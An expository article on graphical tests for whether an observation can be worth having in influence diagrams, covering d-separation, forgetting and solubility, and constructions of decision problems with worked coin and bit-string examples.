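# Graphical tests for the value of information in decision problems with forgetting

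## When an observation is worth having, and how a graph can show that it is not

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes are chance events, decisions and an outcome that the decision-maker wants to maximize, and its arrows never form a loop. Decision analysts developed the format in the mid-1970s as a compact alternative to decision trees, which grow exponentially with the number of variables. An arrow into a chance event or into the outcome marks a dependence. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker knows the variable at the tail when choosing. That variable, which can be an earlier decision, is called an *observation* of the decision.

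Planning a holiday is a simple example. The traveller sees the weather forecast and then picks an activity, and both the weather and the activity influence the traveller's enjoyment. The graph has four arrows: weather → forecast, forecast → activity, weather → enjoyment, and activity → enjoyment. There is no arrow from weather to activity because the traveller has to choose before knowing the weather.

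One can sometimes prove from the graph alone that an observation is useless, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. Such proofs save work when computing a good plan, and researchers also use them to study which signals an AI agent has any reason to attend to.

### What one observation is worth

A graph becomes a full decision problem once each chance event and the outcome has a probability distribution that depends only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. For the decisions, the decision-maker instead chooses a *policy*, a rule for each decision that determines what to choose given its observations. A policy may be random, but Lee and Bareinboim showed in *Characterizing Optimal Mixed Policies* (2020) that some policy without randomness always does as well as the best random one. The *maximum expected utility* is the highest expected value of the outcome that any policy reaches.

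Now take an observation Z of a decision X, and delete the arrow between them. The *value of information* of Z for X, as Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, define it, is a difference:

value of information = maximum expected utility with the arrow Z → X − maximum expected utility without it

In their example, Z is a fair coin flip, X is a call of heads or tails, and the outcome Y is 1 for a correct call and 0 for a wrong one. A caller who sees the coin can score 1 every time, while one who doesn't scores 0.5 on average under any policy, so the value of information is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because this value is strictly positive, Z is *material* for X; if it were zero, Z would be *immaterial*. The value can never be negative, because a decision-maker who sees Z can ignore it. Both terms in the subtraction are maxima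 over whole policies, so in a problem with several decisions, all of them may change when the arrow from Z to X is removed.

*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026), which works with game trees, defines the value of information as a ratio rather than a difference. Under that definition, the coin is worth 1 / 0.5 = 2.

The 0.5 is specific to the coin game, but the game's graph (Z → X, X → Y, Z → Y) also fits many other games. For example, if the caller wins 1 whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the call, the graph still fits, yet seeing the coin is worth nothing. This graph therefore doesn't determine whether the observation has value. If the arrow Z → Y is deleted, the reward depends on the call alone, so the same call is best whichever way the coin lands. Z is immaterial in every decision problem with the graph Z → X → Y.

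Knowing that Z is not worth observing shrinks the search for a good policy. There are two policies without Z, "heads" and "tails", and four with it, one for each way of mapping the coin to a call. The difference grows quickly with more observations. A yes-or-no decision has 65,536 deterministic rules with four yes-or-no observations and about 4.3 billion with five.

### d-separation

The argument about Z → X → Y relied on the reward being independent of the coin once the call is known. *d-separation* is the general rule for reading such independences from a graph. Applying it means checking, for each path, whether a set S of known variables blocks the path at some node W. A path may follow arrows in either direction.

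- In a chain, A → W → B, knowing W blocks the path. If the forecast influences enjoyment only through the activity, then someone who knows the activity learns nothing more about enjoyment from that route.
- In a fork, A ← W → B, knowing W also blocks the path. Forecast and enjoyment both depend on the weather, and this connection disappears for someone who already knows the weather.
- In a *collider*, A → W ← B, the rule flips. The path is closed to begin with, and knowing W, or any descendant of W, opens it. Two separate coin flips have nothing to do with each other, but if a friend reveals that they match, then seeing one coin gives away the other.

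If S blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them, and A and B are independent given S under every set of probabilities that fits the graph. If at least one path stays open, A and B are *d-connected* given S. Some set of probabilities that fits the graph then makes them dependent given S, but others may not.

### What a graphical test can promise

A graphical test takes a diagram and an observation and returns "ruled out" or "not ruled out" without using any numbers. The test is *sound* if it rules out an observation only when that observation is immaterial in every decision problem on the graph. It is *complete* if it rules out every such observation. So if a complete test returns "not ruled out", the observation is material in at least one decision problem on the graph. It may still be immaterial in the problem at hand, as in the example of the coin that pays out for heads regardless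 of the call.

A test that is sound but incomplete may fail to rule out an observation only because the test is weak. Carey and colleagues give the simple example of a test that declares all observations of X immaterial if no directed path (one that follows the arrows forward) leads from X to Y. This test is never wrong to call an observation immaterial, but it cannot rule out Z in the graph Z → X → Y, where Z is useless even though X influences Y.

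### The test for a single decision

For diagrams with one decision there is a test that is both sound and complete. Z can be material for X if and only if two conditions hold:

1. X is an ancestor of Y, so that a directed path runs from X to Y.
2. Z is d-connected to Y given X and the other observations of X.

In the holiday diagram, the activity influences enjoyment, and the path forecast ← weather → enjoyment is open because the traveller does not know the weather, so the forecast can be material. If the traveller can also look out of the window, the diagram gains the arrow weather → activity. The weather is then one of the other observations and blocks the path, so the test shows that the forecast is not material.

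An observation that fails the test is useless. If X has no directed path to Y, X cannot affect the outcome, so all rules for X score the same, including those that ignore Z.

Suppose instead that the second condition fails. Write c for the values of the other observations. d-separation then gives

E[Y | x, z, c] = E[Y | x, c]

for every choice x and every value z that can occur. A decision-maker who has seen z and c wants the x that makes the left side largest. But z does not appear on the right side, so the same x is best for every z. A rule that looks only at c and picks this x loses nothing, and the arrow Z → X can go.

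One might worry about dropping several observations on the strength of such verdicts. Suppose the caller watches the coin through two cameras. Each camera is immaterial, since the other one suffices, but losing both costs 0.5. This cannot happen to observations that the test rules out. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that in a single-decision problem some optimal policy ignores all of them at once. (The test rules out neither camera, because the path from each one back to the coin and on to the reward stays open.)

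To show that an observation Z that passes the test can have value, we need to build a decision problem on the given graph in which it does. The test's first condition gives us a *control path*, a directed path from X to Y. The second gives us an *info path*, a path from Z to Y that stays open given X and the other observations.

Z is now correlated with Y, but that is not enough to make Z worth observing. Suppose Y = Z + X, where Z and X are each 0 or 1. Z carries information about Y, but X = 1 is the best choice whatever Z is, so observing Z gains nothing. We have to choose the numbers so that the *best choice* depends on Z. There are two constructions that do this, depending on whether the info path contains a collider.

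If the info path has no colliders, copying bits is enough to make Z worth observing. The path then has a single source V, which may be Z itself, with arrows leading from V to Z on one side and to Y on the other. Let V be a fair random bit, and let every later variable on the info path copy it. Let the variables on the control path copy X, and let every variable off these two paths be a constant. The outcome is 1 if the two bits that arrive at Y match, and 0 otherwise. If the paths merge before Y, the bits are compared where they merge. A decision-maker who sees Z sets X = Z and scores 1. The other observations are all constants, because any observation on the info path would have blocked it. Without Z, the decision-maker can therefore only guess the bit, and scores 0.5 on average.

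Copying fails when the info path contains a collider. The smallest case is Z → W ← U → Y, where X observes Z and W but not U, and X → Y is the control path. Z and U share no common source, so nothing that Z copies can reveal U. The way out is to let W be the XOR of the two, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ:

- Z and U are independent fair bits.
- W = Z XOR U.
- Y = 1 if X = U, and 0 otherwise.

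A decision-maker who observes both Z and W can compute Z XOR W = Z XOR Z XOR U = U, and so scores 1. Without Z, the score drops to 0.5, because W alone gives no information about U. If W = 0, Z and U are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. If W = 1, one is 0 and the other is 1, and the two cases are again equally likely. Z alone doesn't help either, so W works like an encrypted message and Z like its key.

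The same construction works for longer info paths. Each fork on the path generates a fresh random bit, and each collider is the XOR of its two neighbours. Taking the XOR of Z with all the colliders cancels every bit except the last, which is the one that matters for Y. If the decision-maker observes a descendant of a collider instead of the collider itself, the variables in between copy the collider's value to that descendant.

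Fagiuoli and Zaffalon proposed the criterion in 1998 and proved it sound. Nielsen and Jensen attempted a proof of completeness in 1999, but they inferred that an observation has value just because the outcome depends on it, and Y = Z + X is a counterexample to that inference. Everitt and colleagues gave what they describe as the first correct proof of completeness, in work first circulated in 2019, and Lee and Bareinboim reached the same result independently.

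### Several decisions, and what the later ones forget

Forgetting is possible only when a problem has two or more decisions, and the diagram must then specify which earlier information is still available at each later decision. The traditional assumption is *perfect recall*, or no-forgetting, under which the decisions are ordered and the information available at each one includes all earlier decisions and everything that was observed when they were made.

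*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first published in 2000) uses diagrams that drop this assumption. In these "limited-memory" diagrams, each decision can depend only on the variables with arrows into it. In the paper's example, a vet gives a pig an unreliable test for a disease once a month for three months, and decides each time whether to treat it. In the fourth month the breeder sells the pig at a price that depends on its health. The breeder keeps no records on individual pigs, so each treatment decision rests on that month's test alone, although the earlier tests and treatments would provide considerable information about the pig's present state. Forgetting can also be deliberate. *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search* (2013) points out that basing a decision on fewer observations may give a worse policy but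 make it much easier to find.

When a decision problem involves forgetting, backward induction, the standard way of solving it, may stop working. Backward induction starts with the last decision and finds the best choice for each combination of its observations. It then fixes that rule, treats the decision as a chance event that follows it, and moves to the decision before. This works only if the last decision has a rule that is best *whatever rules the earlier decisions follow*, since those rules have not been chosen yet. Perfect recall guarantees that such a rule exists. Whoever makes the last decision knows what was observed and chosen at the earlier ones, so knowing the rules behind those choices would not help.

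The method does not require perfect recall, though. It is enough that, under some order of the decisions, information forgotten by the time of each decision no longer matters to that choice. A diagram with this property is *soluble*. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, state the condition using d-separation. Each decision is given an extra parent, called a policy node, which represents the rule that the decision follows. The diagram is soluble if, for some order, each decision together with its observations d-separates the policy nodes of all earlier decisions from the outcomes that the current decision can influence. Otherwise, it is *insoluble*.

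Here is a small diagram of each kind, with a first decision X, a second decision X′ and an outcome Y:

| Kind | Arrows | What X′ has forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | Z → X, Z → X′, X → X′, Z → Y, X → Y, X′ → Y | Nothing |
| Soluble, without perfect recall | Z → X, Z → W, X → W, W → X′, W → Y, X′ → Y | Z and X, but they affect Y only through W and X′, and X′ observes W |
| Insoluble | Z → X, X → X′, X′ → Y, Z → Y | Z, which still affects Y directly |

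The soluble diagram could describe a driver who hears a traffic report (Z), picks a road (X), reaches a junction at some hour (W) and picks the next road (X′). If the time the driver arrives at the destination depends only on that hour and the second road, the driver can safely forget the report and the first choice.

The insoluble diagram comes from Carey and colleagues, and it is small enough to check by hand that neither order of X and X′ works. Z and the policy node of X both point into X, which makes X a collider. If X comes first, observing X at X′ opens the path from the policy node of X through X and Z to Y. If X′ comes first, its policy node reaches Y through X′ itself, and observing Z does not block that path.

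Let Z be a fair bit that only X observes, and let the score Y be 1 if X′ = Z and 0 otherwise. X can pass the bit on, so X is in effect a message to X′, and the best rule for X′ depends on how X encodes Z. If X copies Z, then X′ should copy X. If X is the opposite of Z, then X′ should reverse X. If X is always 0, then X′ can only guess. No rule for X′ is best for every rule X might follow, so backward induction cannot start. Improving one rule at a time does not solve the problem either. Suppose both decisions are always 0, which gives an expected score of 0.5. Changing only the rule for X leaves the score at 0.5 because X′ ignores the message, and changing only the rule for X′ also leaves it there because the message carries no information about Z. Reaching a score of 1 requires changing both rules together.

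## Testing a diagram with several decisions, step by step

No known test is both sound and complete for every diagram with several decisions. There are four partial tests, and it makes sense to run them in order, starting with the one that takes the least work. Together they classify each observation as *ruled out* (immaterial in every decision problem on the graph), *possible* (material in at least one), or *undecided*.

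| Step | Where it applies | What it can return |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The two single-decision checks | Every diagram | Ruled out, or no verdict |
| 2. The criterion of van Merwijk and colleagues | Soluble diagrams, for observations that are chance events | Ruled out or possible |
| 3. The Lee–Bareinboim test | Every diagram, after step 1 | Ruled out, or no verdict |
| 4. Theorem 8 of Carey and colleagues | Diagrams where every decision and observation meets three conditions | Possible, or undecided |

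### Step 1: The two single-decision checks

Go through each decision X and each of its observations C. Rule C out if either of these holds:

- No directed path leads from X to the outcome Y.
- X and its other observations d-separate C from Y.

Both checks remain sound when there are other decisions. If we fix the best rules for all the other decisions, those decisions behave like chance events and X is the only decision left. The argument for a single decision then shows that ignoring C at X does not lower expected utility.

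Deleting one arrow can make another unnecessary, so the checks must be repeated. In the insoluble diagram from before, X sees a coin Z and passes a message to X′ (Z → X → X′ → Y and Z → Y). If X′ sees the coin as well, the message is useless, because X′ and Z together d-separate X from Y. Deleting X → X′ leaves X with no directed path to Y, so Z → X is deleted too, although it passed both checks at first. Lee and Bareinboim give an algorithm that needs only one pass, working backwards from the last decision, and prove that it always ends in the same pruned diagram.

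With several decisions, surviving these checks no longer proves that an observation can be material, and the remaining steps deal with the survivors.

### Step 2: If the diagram is soluble

The next step is to check whether the original diagram is soluble, meaning that under some order of the decisions, everything forgotten is irrelevant to later choices. For soluble diagrams, van Merwijk and colleagues prove that an observation of a chance event can be material if and only if it survives the repeated pruning of step 1. Nilsson and Lauritzen had already shown that the pruning is sound. The new result is that it is also complete, so this step deletes no further arrows but confirms that the remaining observations of chance events can be material. The same criterion applies to an observation the decision-maker doesn't yet have, provided the diagram is still soluble after its arrow is added.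 The open-source library *pycid* implements the criterion.

Proving completeness requires building a decision problem in which a given survivor has value. The single-decision recipe can fail here, because a later decision may make the earlier one unnecessary. The paper's example contains the chain Z → X → Z′ → X′ → Y, where Z also affects Y directly. The later decision X′ observes Z, Z′ and a third variable W′. W′ depends on Z′ and on a hidden variable U′, which also affects Y. We want to show that Z can be material for X.

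The obvious first attempt is to let Z be a fair bit, set Z′ equal to X, and set the utility to 1 if X′ equals Z. This is meant to make X copy Z so that the bit is passed down the chain, but observing Z has no value for X because X′ also observes Z directly and can match it whatever X is.

A second reward fixes this by making X′ pass on what it receives through Z′. Let U′ consist of two random bits, at positions 0 and 1, and let W′ reveal the bit at position Z′. X′ must now choose a position and a bit. It earns one point if the chosen bit matches the bit of U′ at the chosen position, and another point if the chosen position equals Z.

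X′ receives only one bit of U′, the one at position Z′, so it must select that position to guarantee the point for the bit. The other point is guaranteed as well only if that position equals Z. Since Z′ copies X, X must therefore copy Z. X can do this when it observes Z, and the two decisions then score 2 every time.

Without Z, X might as well always choose 0. If Z is 0, the total is still 2. If Z is 1, X′ can name position 0, whose bit is known, for a total of 1, or name position 1 and guess the bit, for an expected total of 1.5. The best average is (2 + 1.5) / 2 = 1.75, so the value of information is 0.25. For longer chains, van Merwijk and colleagues give each later decision a reward of this kind and solve the problem from the last decision backwards, for which they need solubility.

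The theorem does not cover observations that are themselves decisions. These can remain after pruning and still be useless, even in a soluble diagram, so any that remain go on to step 3, along with all observations that remain in insoluble diagrams.

### Step 3: The Lee–Bareinboim test

The smallest diagram that needs this step has two decisions, Z and X, which both affect the outcome Y. The decision-maker observes Z before choosing X, so the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Step 1 does not rule Z out, because the arrow Z → Y connects Z to the outcome whatever else the decision-maker knows when choosing X. Yet observing Z does not help, because any set of payoffs has a best pair of choices, and the decision-maker can settle on that pair in advance. For example, if the outcome is 1 when the two choices match, the policy can prescribe "always choose 1" for both.

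This argument uses Lee and Bareinboim's proof that there is always an optimal policy without randomness. Under such a policy, anyone who knows all of a decision's observations also knows the decision, which is then an *implied variable*. To find everything that a set of variables implies, we add each decision whose observations are all in the set, and repeat until nothing changes. A decision with no observations, like Z above, is implied even by the empty set. When we check d-separation, the enlarged set can block paths that the original set leaves open. Here it blocks the path X ← Z → Y, because Z is implied.

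The test also relies on *fixing*. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) explains it with an example in which two decisions observe the same signal, which is otherwise unrelated to anything that affects the outcome. Step 1 cannot remove the signal from either decision, because it still influences the outcome through the other one. But the best policy's expected outcome is an average of its expected outcomes for each value of the signal, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Both decisions can therefore act as if the signal always had its best value, without observing it. If a variable's best value depends on other things, the variable is still dispensable when that value can be computed from the decision's remaining observations.

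To run the general test, we first have to choose:

- T, the decisions whose rules we want to simplify.
- K, the observations that those decisions keep.
- F, the variables to fix. F has to include every observation of the decisions in T that is in neither K nor T, and it may include other variables.
- H, a set of hidden causes, which may be empty.
- An order of all the variables in T, K and F.

The lemma then has three requirements. They use policy nodes, the extra parents that represent the rules behind the decisions.

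- **I.** T and K, together with everything they imply, d-separate the policy nodes of T from Y.
- **II.** Take any kept observation C, and consider the members of T and K that come before it in the order, together with everything they imply. These have to d-separate C from H, from the earlier variables in F, and from the policy nodes of the earlier decisions in T.
- **III.** Each decision in T comes after all of its observations and before all of its descendants.

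If they hold, the expected outcome under the best deterministic policy takes the form

E[Y] = Σ y · P_t(y, k) · P(h) · ∏ P(f | earlier variables, h) · ∏ π(x | observations of x)

where the sum runs over all values of the variables. P_t(y, k) is the probability of the outcome y and the kept observations k when the decisions in T take the values t. The first product has one factor for each variable in F, and the second has one for each decision in T, with π as its rule. The important thing is that F does not appear in P_t(y, k). Choosing convenient values for F therefore leaves the relation between decisions and outcome untouched.

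The theorem's further condition ensures that the convenient values can be worked out at each decision from the observations it keeps. To check this for a decision X in T, one first marks the observations that X keeps. One then marks any decision whose observations are all marked, and any variable in F whose probabilities depend only on marked variables, and repeats this until nothing changes. (Hidden causes don't need to be marked, since they too can take their best values.) If this marks all the original observations of X, and the same works for every other decision in T, then all the decisions in T can stop observing F at once without loss.

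In the example with Z and X, let T = {X} and F = {Z}, leave K and H empty, and put Z before X. Requirement I holds because Z is implied, which blocks the path from the policy node of X through X and Z to Y. Requirement II holds because there is nothing to check, and the order satisfies Requirement III. In the marking step, X keeps no observations, but Z has none either and is marked immediately. The test therefore rules out Z, the only observation of X.

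Unlike the previous diagram, the next one, which follows an example from Lee and Bareinboim, is not soluble. It has two decisions, X₂, made after observing C₃, and X₁, made after observing C₁ and C₂. C₂ depends on C₁, C₃ and X₂, and the outcome depends on C₁, X₁ and X₂. Step 1 removes nothing, because C₃ is connected to the outcome through C₂ and X₁, and observing C₂ at X₁ gives some information about the choice at X₂.

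Now let T = {X₁, X₂}, K = {C₁} and F = {C₂, C₃}, with H empty and the order C₃, C₁, X₂, C₂, X₁. Requirement I holds because X₁, X₂ and C₁ are the only parents of Y. Requirement II holds because C₃ is the only variable before C₁ and the two are independent. The order satisfies III. It remains to do the marking:

- X₂ keeps nothing. C₃ depends on nothing earlier, so we can mark it, and it was all that X₂ observed.
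- X₁ keeps C₁. We can again mark C₃, then X₂, whose only observation is marked, and then C₂, which depends only on marked variables.

The test therefore rules out both C₂ and C₃. The best policy can hold X₂ constant and let X₁ depend only on C₁. Observing C₂ would help in choosing X₁ only if X₂ were unpredictable, and X₂ would be unpredictable only if it depended on C₃.

The test succeeds if any choice of T, K, F, H and order works, so you can't conclude much from one failed attempt. Even if every choice fails, you can't conclude "possible", because nobody knows whether the test is complete. Bareinboim and colleagues still list a complete characterization for policies with observations as an open problem.

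### Step 4: Theorem 8

Carey and colleagues approach the gap from the other side, with conditions under which observations in an insoluble diagram *can* be material. The theorem requires all of the following:

- **A.** Every decision has a directed path to Y.
- **B.** Every observation of every decision X is d-connected to Y given X and its other observations.
- **C.** For every decision X and every observation Z of X, the policy node of X is d-connected to Y given a particular set. The set consists of all decisions other than Z, all observations of those decisions other than Z, and everything that these variables imply.

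If A, B and C hold, then for each observation of each decision there is a decision problem on the graph in which that observation is material. (The preprint's sentence introducing the theorem describes such a graph as "incompatible" with materiality, but the theorem and its proof show the opposite.) Conditions A and B mean that step 1 finds nothing to delete. Condition C means that requirement I of the Lee–Bareinboim lemma fails throughout the diagram. The theorem thus shows that requirement I is necessary for this class of diagrams, because when it fails everywhere, no sound test could rule out the materiality of any observation.

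The coin-and-message diagram (Z → X → X′ → Y and Z → Y) shows what the theorem adds, because none of the older tests determines whether the message X can be material for X′. Step 1 leaves X in place because X is connected to Y through the coin. Step 2 does not apply, since the diagram is insoluble and X is a decision. In step 3, X must be in F, so T can only be {X′} and K must be empty. Requirement I then fails because the path from the policy node of X′ through X′, X and Z to Y is open.

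Theorem 8 gives an answer. Both decisions have a directed path to Y, which is condition A. For B, the coin is connected to Y by its own arrow, and the message is connected through the coin. Condition C needs a check for each of the two observations:

| Observation | Set to condition on | Open path |
|---|---|---|
| Z, seen by X | X, X′ | policy node of X → X ← Z → Y |
| X, seen by X′ | X′ | policy node of X′ → X′ ← X ← Z → Y |

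All three conditions hold, so the verdict for both observations is "possible". The game in which X′ has to call the coin confirms this for the message, because the best expected score is 1 with the message and 0.5 without it.

When the observation under test is itself a decision, condition C leaves out that decision's own observations, unless another decision sees them too. In the second row of the table, this excludes Z. If Z were included, it would imply X, since X has no other observation. The path would then be blocked, and the test would wrongly end in "undecided". If X′ also saw the coin, Z would stay in the set and condition C would fail. This is correct, because X′ would then have no use for the message.

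It is also easy to miss that the conditions must hold for *every* decision and observation in the diagram, including those that seem unrelated to the question. The second-reward example shows why the proof needs this. To make one observation valuable, we may have to make later decisions pass on information, which works only if they have useful observations of their own.

If condition A or B fails, step 1 was incomplete, and the remedy is to delete the arrow and test again. If C fails for an observation that step 3 can rule out, the remedy is to delete that arrow as well and start over. A verdict of "possible" then strictly concerns only the pruned diagram, because a deleted observation that was useless alongside Z might be able to replace Z when Z is removed. If C fails and there is nothing to delete in step 3, Theorem 8 gives no verdict on any observation in the diagram.

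Failing condition C is not evidence that an observation is useless. In the earlier driver's diagram, the traffic report fails C because it affects the final arrival time only through the hour at the junction, which the second decision observes. Since that diagram is soluble, step 2 shows that the report can still be worth having.

The driver's diagram and the coin-and-message diagram can be combined so that both feed the same outcome. The combined diagram is insoluble, so step 2 no longer helps. Steps 1 and 3 delete nothing, and the traffic report alone prevents Theorem 8 from applying. The four tests therefore leave every observation undecided, including the message, which Theorem 8 could handle in the coin-and-message diagram alone. It is easy to show by hand that each observation can be material, by letting the outcome depend on only one half of the diagram at a time. The difficult cases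 are those where the parts are entangled and this shortcut is unavailable.

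## Building a decision problem in which the observation matters

Theorem 8 states that in a diagram that meets its three conditions, every observation is material in at least one decision problem. Carey and colleagues prove this by constructing such a problem for an observation Z₀ and the decision X₀ that observes it. They select certain paths in the diagram, put random bits and rewards on them, and make every other variable a constant. The last step is to show that no policy can reach the top score once X₀ stops observing Z₀.

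Insolubility makes this construction harder. Another decision may have access to information that X₀ lacks, and may convey enough information to X₀ that Z₀ is no longer needed.

### When another decision passes on the answer

The paper's main example has two decisions, X′ and X₀. Its arrows are:

- Z₀ → X₀ → Y, which is the control path
- Z₀ → W ← U → Y, which is the info path
- Z₀ → X′ and W → X′, so X′ observes both Z₀ and W
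- X′ → X₀, so X₀ observes X′ as well as Z₀

Suppose we use the XOR construction for single decisions. Z₀ and U are fair bits, W = Z₀ XOR U, and Y is 1 if X₀ = U. X′ is meant to copy W, and X₀ to combine this with Z₀ to work out U. But X′ observes both Z₀ and W, so it can compute U and pass it on. X₀ then achieves Y = 1 by copying X′, so Z₀ is immaterial for X₀.

This shortcut works because the whole answer fits into the one-bit message. The repaired version makes the answer longer than the message:

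- Z₀ is a fair bit, and U consists of two fair bits, at positions 0 and 1.
- W is the bit of U at position Z₀.
- X′ has only two options, so it can send only one bit.
- X₀ names a position and a bit. Y is 1 if U has that bit at that position, and 0 otherwise.

If X₀ observes Z₀, the best policy is for X′ to copy W and for X₀ to output the position Z₀ and the bit it received, which scores 1 every time.

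Without Z₀, the best possible average is 0.75. To see why, consider the four combinations of Z₀ and W, which are equally likely. The table gives the chance that each possible answer is correct:

| Answer of X₀ | Z₀ = 0, W = 0 | Z₀ = 0, W = 1 | Z₀ = 1, W = 0 | Z₀ = 1, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 0, bit 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position 0, bit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position 1, bit 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
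| Position 1, bit 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

X₀ now sees only the message, which has two possible values, so a deterministic policy can use at most two of the four answers. Each answer is certain to be correct in only one column. Even if X′ always triggers the better of the two answers, at most two columns score 1 and the others score at most 0.5, so the average is at most (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.75. The policy in which X′ copies W and X₀ always names position 0 reaches this average. The value of information is therefore 0.25.

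### Why lucky answers are not enough

The general proof changes bits that cannot be observed when making the decisions to show that the best score without Z₀ is below the maximum. This is all it has to show, so it does not calculate a figure like 0.75.

Suppose that Z₀ = 0 and U = 01, so position 0 holds a 0 and position 1 holds a 1. Suppose also that some policy makes X₀ name position 1 and bit 1, which is correct. If U had been 00, W would still have been 0, so X′ and X₀ would have observed the same values and given the same answer, which would have been wrong. Since U = 00 also has positive probability, the policy scores less than 1 on average.

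To score 1 every time, X₀ must therefore specify exactly Z₀ and W. This requires four different answers, but a one-bit message can produce only two.

An info path with more colliders needs a chain of random strings. Each string gives a position in the next one, and each collider reveals the bit at that position. Each string needs a separate position for every possible value of the string before it, so the lengths grow quickly. If the first string has one bit, the next three have 2, 4 and 16 bits.

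X₀ must now report the starting position and all the revealed bits. The outcome depends directly only on the last string, which is not enough to check the whole report, so the outcome is 1 if *some* set of earlier strings would make the report fit the last string. A wrong report can therefore pass by luck. But by the same argument as before, if any part of the report is wrong, there are strings that make it fail the check while leaving everything the decisions observe unchanged.

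### Choosing the paths

In a larger diagram, the proof needs three kinds of path:

- **The control path** starts at a chance event A, passes through Z₀ and X₀, and follows the arrows to Y. If Z₀ is a chance event, A is Z₀ itself. If Z₀ is a decision, A is a chance event that Z₀ observed.
- **Info paths** run to Y from each observation through which the control path enters a decision.
- **Auxiliary paths** follow the arrows from each collider on an info path to Y, so that the revealed bit can reach the outcome.

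In the example above, the auxiliary path is W → X′ → X₀ → Y. Auxiliary paths always exist under the theorem's conditions, because a collider on an open info path must be a decision or an ancestor of one, and condition A gives every decision a directed path to Y.

Later decisions on the control path need info paths of their own, so that they earn a reward for passing on what X₀ sends.

Remembered decisions, which the criterion of van Merwijk and colleagues leaves out, need special care. Suppose that Z₀ is a decision that observes a fair bit U, that X₀ observes only Z₀, and that U, Z₀ and X₀ all have arrows to Y. There are two obvious candidates for the info path:

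- With Z₀ → Y, the outcome is 1 if X₀ = Z₀. Both decisions can again settle on 1 in advance, so observing Z₀ is worth nothing.
- With Z₀ ← U → Y, the outcome is 1 if X₀ = U. This is the coin-and-message game, with Z₀ as the message, so observing Z₀ is worth 0.5.

The info path for a remembered decision must therefore begin with a chance event that the decision observed. Condition C guarantees a suitable one. If the set in condition C contained everything that Z₀ observed, it would imply Z₀ and block every path that the condition requires. So Z₀ must have an observation outside the set, and this observation must be a chance event because the set includes all the other decisions.

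### Attaching bits and rewards

The chosen paths may overlap. A variable on several paths holds a separate value for each, and Y is the sum of the rewards from all the info paths. Each reward is at most 1.

On an info path without colliders, the reward is 1 if the values arriving along the info path and the control path match. On an info path with colliders, the reward depends on whether the reported positions and bits pass the check described above. If every decision passes on the values as intended, the policy earns every reward with certainty, so any policy with even a small chance of losing a reward is worse. To prove that Z₀ is material, it is enough to show that every policy without it has some chance of losing a reward.

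### How many bits the source needs

One random bit at A may not be enough, because X₀ might get it by another route. The source therefore generates k random bits, with k large enough that the other routes cannot carry them all.

Let b be the largest number of observations available to any one decision, and c the largest number of chosen paths through any one variable. Leaving aside Z₀ and, in some diagrams, one long random string, each observation available to X₀ holds at most one bit for each path through it. Together, these observations hold at most bc bits, however earlier decisions encode information in them.

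The rest of the argument depends on what follows X₀ on the control path. If a chance event or Y itself comes next, X₀ has to pass on all k bits. Without Z₀, X₀ has at most bc bits available, so it cannot pass on all k if k is greater than bc.

If a second decision follows X₀, that decision observes X₀, and the corresponding info path starts with a random string of at least 2^k bits that X₀ observes. The k bits from Z₀ give a position in this string, and X₀ must transmit both the position and the bit found there. Without Z₀, X₀ observes the string but has no information about which bit is needed. X₀ cannot transmit the whole string because it can carry at most k + c bits.

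Carey and colleagues choose the smallest k that satisfies

2^k > (k + c)bc

For example, let b = 2 and c = 3. With k = 5, the left side is 32 and the right side is 48, so five bits are too few. With k = 6, the two sides are 64 and 54, so the rule gives k = 6.

This rule, which also appears in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024), is slightly too weak for the proof. The argument for a chance event after X₀ needs k > bc, but in this example k and bc are both 6. The argument for a second decision has a similar gap, since six bits from other observations could be enough to reveal a six-bit position.

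A larger k fixes both problems. It is enough to require

2^k > (k + c) · 2^(bc)

which gives k = 10 in the example. There are then 1,024 possible positions but at most 64 combinations of the other observations, so at least one combination leaves 16 or more positions open. X₀ would have to send the bits at all of them, and it has room for only 13. Nothing in the construction limits the size of k, so the theorem still holds.

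### Where the construction stops working

Theorem 8 applies when requirement I of the Lee–Bareinboim lemma fails throughout the diagram. The Lee–Bareinboim test can also fail because of requirements II and III or the final marking step. Proving the test complete would require showing that materiality is possible in those cases too.

Carey and colleagues took a first step by showing that suitable paths often exist. Requirements II and III both restrict the order of the variables. If these restrictions contradict each other, they form a cycle in which one variable must come before a second, and so on, until the last must come before the first. One can use such a cycle to construct an info path and a control path that end at the same variable. If that variable is another observation rather than Y, the search starts again from there. This method finds the same paths in the soluble example with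 two rewards that the earlier construction used.

The hard part is turning the paths into a decision problem. In the diagrams that Theorem 8 covers, other decisions can observe an info path only at its colliders, where the observation is a single bit. In other diagrams, they may observe the random string itself.

The paper gives an example with decisions X₁ and X₀. X₁ observes Z₀ and a string V of two random bits. X₀ observes Z₀, X₁ and a chance event C that depends on Z₀. The usual construction fails here because it requires X₁ to pass on a copy of Z₀ along with a bit of V, so X₀ can read Z₀ from X₁ and doesn't need to observe it directly.

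Adding noise solves the problem in this case. X₁ can send only one bit, and C matches Z₀ only 99% of the time. X₀ again specifies a position and a bit. The outcome is 10 points if V has that bit at that position, plus 1 point if the position equals C.

With Z₀, the best policy is for X₁ to send the bit of V at position Z₀, and for X₀ to name that position and bit. This always earns the 10 points and earns the extra point 99% of the time, for an expected score of 10.99.

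Without Z₀, X₀ has two main options:

- It can use C as the position. The extra point is then certain, but C is wrong 1% of the time, and in half of those cases the bit is wrong too. The expected score is 10 × 0.995 + 1 = 10.95.
- X₁ and X₀ can agree always to use position 0. The 10 points are then certain, but C equals 0 only half the time, so the expected score is 10.5.

The best score without Z₀ is thus 10.95, and the value of information is 0.04. Any positive value, however small, shows that Z₀ can be material.

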